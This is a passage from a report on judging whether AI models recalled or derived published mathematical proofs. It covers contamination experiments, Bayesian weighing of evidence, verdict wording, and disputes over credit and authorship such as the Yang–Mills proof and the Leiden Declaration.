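training error = (1 − α) × ordinary error + α × sharpened error

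The sharpened error multiplies the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens by ten. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the correct one is slightly behind, with a probability of 38%. After sharpening, its probability is below 1%, and the error rises about fivefold. This pushes the model much harder to put the correct token clearly ahead.

Accuracy on the 50 included questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and test, while accuracy on the excluded questions hardly changed. Averaged over the tests, the gain from α = 0 to α = 1 was about 10 percentage points for the smallest model and 21 for the largest. The trend with size is less certain than it looks, because the paper calls its largest model OPT-27B, and Meta released no OPT model of that size.

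α measures only added pressure, since a model with α = 0 also memorizes to some extent. Zhang and Emami say that their method is not a contamination detector. But its models could be used to test one, since a good detector should respond more strongly to the 50 included questions as α rises and should not respond to the others.

### How far the results carry over

Ye and colleagues do not claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4. Their experiment shows that a language model can learn to derive answers, but in a setting where recalling them would not help. Commercial models train on web pages full of problems with solutions, and can memorize an answer and learn the method from the same page. When one of them answers a well-known question, both recall and derivation may be available, as they were for the capital of Texas.

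Memory Dial resembles that situation more closely, but its models saw exact copies of the included questions many times. The solutions that a developer's filters miss are often reworded, and the model may see them only once or twice. Zhang and Emami found that pressure to memorize also affected text that occurred only once, though repeated text was still easier to memorize. Their tests were also mostly multiple-choice questions, and a model has to store much less to recall a multiple-choice answer than to recall a proof.

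A detector that works on these models could therefore fail on a commercial one. The developer could reduce that risk by training a version of its model on a few reworded solutions to unpublished problems, then checking which internal signals respond to them. Outsiders could do the same with an open model, but only the developer can do it with the model that produced a disputed answer.

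## Combining the evidence and giving credit

No single test can settle whether a model recalled a particular answer, so a reader usually must combine several weak results. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do this. The reader starts with the odds of recall before any test and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each result (how much more probable that result is if the model recalled the answer than if it derived it).

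The calculation compares only recall and derivation, so the reader should first check the task records for copying. If the model opened a page with the answer and then replaced its own result with that answer, the calculation is unnecessary.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a model has solved a competition problem whose solution was online before the training cutoff, and the task records contain no sign of copying. The reader thinks models recall about one in five such answers. The written steps don't lead to the final answer, a result with a likelihood ratio of 6 in favor of recall. The model also fails most altered versions of the problem, a result with a ratio of 3 in the same direction. These numbers are invented.

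| Stage | Odds of recall | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| After the break in the steps (× 6) | 6 to 4 | 60% |
| After the failures on altered versions (× 3) | 18 to 4 | 82% |

To turn odds into a probability, divide the first number by the sum of both, so 18 to 4 becomes 18/22.

Multiplying both ratios is correct only if the second result is as strong evidence after the first as it would be alone. Here it probably isn't, because a model at the limit of its ability may make a slip, correct it silently and then fail the altered versions, all without recalling anything. Suppose models fail the altered versions after 60% of recalled answers and 20% of derived ones, which gives the ratio of 3. Among answers that already have a break in the steps, the figures might be 75% and 50%. The second ratio is then only 1.5, and the odds of recall are 9 to 4, or a probability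 of 69%.

A good result on the altered versions would have been evidence that the model derived the answer. With the original figures, models pass the altered versions after 40% of recalled answers and 80% of derived ones, a ratio of 0.5. The odds of recall would therefore fall from 6:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%.

A lucky guess is neither recall nor derivation. If a guess is plausible, the reader should compare recall with all the other explanations, including guessing. This lowers the first ratio, because guesses also leave breaks in the steps.

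### Where the numbers could come from

The starting odds that a model recalled its answer depend mainly on whether it could have stored a solution. They should be higher for a famous problem with dozens of solutions online than for an obscure one, and higher still if the model passes a completion test. Past cases can set an upper limit on these odds. Aletheia correctly answered 13 questions as Erdős intended them, and nine of those turned out to have published solutions. At most nine answers could have come whole from a known publication, and Aletheia may have recalled far fewer.

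To measure a likelihood ratio, researchers need answers they already know were recalled or derived. Suppose they found breaks in the steps of 24 out of 200 recalled solutions and 4 out of 200 derived ones. Those rates are 12% and 2%, so the ratio is 6. Because so few derived solutions had breaks, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 17.

Nobody has done this for most of the tests. The closest published figures are for related questions. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, exact 50-token completions were about 18 times as common for training passages as for unseen ones, but that is evidence about whether a passage was in the training data, not whether the model used it. On problems the models couldn't solve unaided, METR's detector flagged runs that used a planted clue about 26 times as often as runs that didn't.

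A reader who has to estimate the ratios should try a range of values. If the first ratio in the example is between 3 and 10 and the second is between 1.5 and 3, the probability of recall is between 53% and 88%. With starting odds of 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 4, it is between 31% and 75%. Publishing the range and what it assumes lets other people substitute their own assumptions. Reporting only "82%" would suggest more precision than anyone has.

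### Wording the verdict

Five verdicts cover most cases:

| Verdict | When to use it | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | The log shows that the model read the answer first and then adopted it | "The model took this answer from [page], which it opened during the task." |
| Probably recalled | The model could have learned an earlier solution in training, the records give no sign of copying, and the whole plausible range is above 50% | "The model probably recalled this solution from [source] or from a text that repeats it." |
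| Rediscovered | An earlier solution exists, and there is good evidence that the model neither learned nor read it | "[Author] proved this in [year]. The model appears to have found it independently." |
| Derived with known techniques | A thorough search finds the methods but no finished solution | "We found no earlier proof. The argument adapts the method of [author]." |
| Undetermined | The plausible range includes 50%, or the evidence is too thin to estimate one | "The argument matches [source]. We can't tell whether the model recalled it." |

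By these rules, the worked example is "probably recalled" with starting odds of 1 to 4 and "undetermined" with starting odds of 1 to 10. Two careful readers who agree on every test result can therefore reach different verdicts if they choose different starting odds.

"Rediscovered" is the hardest verdict to justify. Google's team labeled four of Aletheia's solutions "independent rediscovery", although it suspected recall in one and couldn't rule it out in the others. Most of those cases would count as "undetermined" in this report.

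One answer may also need more than one label. ProofCouncil's Möbius band solution, for example, took its outline from Schwartz, but the system adapted it. Labeling the whole solution either "recalled" or "derived" would leave out one of those contributions.

The verdict should also identify the text it covers. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge analyzed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and found that the Lean version doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, one proof could closely follow an earlier publication while the other doesn't, so a comparison with the literature would have to cover both.

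### A missing citation and a recalled solution

An earlier author deserves a citation whether the model recalled the proof or rediscovered it, so nobody needs to know which happened before giving credit.

A missing citation doesn't show that the model recalled a solution. In First Proof's June round, the referees found faulty references in most submissions, although the solutions had been kept private. Models evidently leave out sources even when they have no finished solution to recall. A citation doesn't rule out recall either. Aletheia's answer to Problem 333 used an existing argument and cited the paper it came from.

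Some proofs fall between those cases because they extend someone's published work. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes an OpenAI proof that starts where his own paper left off and gets past the limits of his strategy. He thinks specialists in other fields probably know the techniques it uses, but he doesn't yet understand why the approach was a natural one to try. On this account, the model did more than recall his paper, but the paper still deserves substantial credit for the proof.

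Credit is harder to settle when the earlier work is unpublished, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute. Outsiders can't point out a missing citation to a private draft, as any specialist can for a published paper. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the underlying question as whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools on unpublished discoveries.

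### What the Leiden Declaration asks of authors

Mathematicians have begun to write rules for these situations. On June 2, 2026, a working group of 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a conference in the Netherlands the previous September. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it. One of the questions behind it, according to Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* (2026), is how to tell whether an AI proof is new or cleverly reworks existing work without proper attribution.

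Four of its recommendations to individual mathematicians bear on provenance:

- **Disclosure.** Papers should have a section on the tools and computing resources the authors used, including language models.
- **Attribution.** Because AI tools are known to attribute ideas poorly, authors should actively look for the sources that made a result possible. Where they can't attribute it satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper.
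- **Responsibility.** The human authors alone answer for the correctness of the argument and for complete and accurate citations.
- **Authorship.** Credit belongs to people and not to automated systems.

The attribution rule is the most useful one when an answer's origin is uncertain, because authors can follow it without knowing what happened inside the model. Suppose a model's proof closely matches an argument from a 1982 paper. The authors can cite the paper, describe where they searched for other sources, and add that they don't know whether the model learned the argument from it. These statements would be true whichever verdict was correct.

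These recommendations aren't binding unless a journal or professional society adopts them. The disclosure rule also allows a paper to name the model it used without including a prompt or a log.

Johannes Schmitt, a member of the working group, gave much more detail in a paper that combined proofs from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with passages written by Claude. He labeled every paragraph as human or AI-written and linked to the prompts and transcripts. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* praises the transparency but warns that such labeling takes time and could become impractical. For provenance, the transcripts matter more than the labels, because a label shows who or what wrote a paragraph but not whether the model recalled the argument in it. Readers can at least check the transcripts for copying and for sources that came up along the way.

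### Who signs the proof

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic credit authors differently. Feng and colleagues, the Google team behind the Aletheia results, list only people. OpenAI lists only the company, as in its paper on the unit distance conjecture. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck explained that the whole company had contributed, so it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof at the end (Computational Complexity, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026). Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, as Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026.

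Anthropic's practice conflicts with the position of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which most publishers follow. The committee holds that AI tools can't be authors because they can't take responsibility for the work. A company can take responsibility, and can correct or withdraw a paper, but a reader who sees only the company's name won't know whom to ask about the prompts.

Some mathematicians declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because they think an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes be credited as its author. In reply, Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the humans-only rule as a political position and concedes that it doesn't follow logically from the concept of an author. That seems right, because authorship can record both who found the argument and who must answer for errors and missing citations. "Claude" may be a more accurate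 record of who found the argument than the name of a person who typed one prompt, but only people or institutions can answer for its faults.

A reader can't tell from any of these practices whether the model derived the proof. If Claude had recalled it from an old paper, listing either Claude or the person who prompted it as the author would credit the wrong party. OpenAI says that attribution should "honestly reflect how a result was produced" (quoted in GMX's *Attribution should honestly reflect how a result was produced, says OpenAI*). Following that principle would require evidence of where the proof came from as well as a list of names.

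### The Yang–Mills proof and Tadeusz Balaban

OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof shows how earlier work can go uncredited even when the model is very unlikely to have recalled a finished solution. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. One of the Millennium Prize problems is to prove that the theory is well defined and has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that it predicts no massless particles. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the first part. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and its Lean version is about a million lines.

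The AI proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that Balaban's program had no obvious obstacle but was very complicated. Witten believes people would have finished it by the 1990s if there had been "ten Balabans".

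Five outside physicists reviewed the proof and accepted it on November 10. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, the November 25 statement by Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), added that the earlier work the construction rests on "is not properly credited". The Lean version of the proof couldn't reveal the missing credit. They didn't name the earlier work, but Mint's account makes Balaban's the obvious candidate.

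"Derived with known techniques" fits this case best. Balaban left the program unfinished, so the model had no complete proof of his to recall, although it may well have recalled or looked up many of the parts. This verdict is provisional because the reviewers don't claim to fully understand the 1,147 pages, so they can't yet separate Balaban's contribution from the model's. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, mentions in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* that Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman had been posting their own AI-assisted work on the problem. Anyone auditing the proof would need to compare the dates of those posts with September 9, when OpenAI says its model produced the proof.

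OpenAI publishes results whose sources nobody has fully traced. It explains in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its manuscripts are "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organize groups that turn them into scientific understanding. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI won't seek academic credit for its models' discoveries, and that the groups are to make sure the results credit the researchers and ideas the models drew on. According to Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Sztuczna inteligencja dokonuje odkryć. Jak ułożyć współpracę między AI a akademią?*, the experts are unpaid, but they can publish their own conclusions and don't have to sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI also gave the Simons Foundation $5 million for workshops and conferences on AI results.

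One argument for this arrangement is that specialists are more likely than a company to recognize an old technique. But it shifts the search for sources to volunteers, after the announcement has already drawn attention to the company. It also fits poorly with the Leiden Declaration, which makes human authors responsible for citations, because a proof released as raw data has no human author.

Other mathematicians object to the speed of announcements. In September, 25 leading mathematicians wrote that labs often announce solutions "in a rush", with no time to cite relevant earlier work, and that this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism (quoted at length in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). The unit distance result had already drawn a similar complaint about "inadequate attribution of related ideas" in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*. But haste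 doesn't explain the Yang–Mills case. By its own dates, OpenAI had the proof for 47 days before announcing it and waited for the Lean version to be finished. It could have used some of that time to trace the sources.

The reviewers then kept the manuscript private while they checked its correctness and attribution, which brought the opposite complaint. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releases called for immediate publication. Woit argued in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that a month of secrecy had kept knowledgeable people from finding out what OpenAI had really done. Douglas and colleagues replied that a short, fixed delay lets a result appear with an account of what it establishes, and they cited the missing credit as a reason for such a delay. But they accepted that the group applying such a policy shouldn't set it, and on November 25 they released everything they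 had, marked as unassessed.

Early release has the better record for finding missing sources. Google's specialists had already searched the literature on Erdős problem 935 when van Doorn recognized the argument, and he could do so only because the paper was online. Few people know Balaban's techniques, and five reviewers are unlikely to include everyone who could recognize a borrowed lemma. A short delay could still be worthwhile if the lab used it to add references it already knew were missing.
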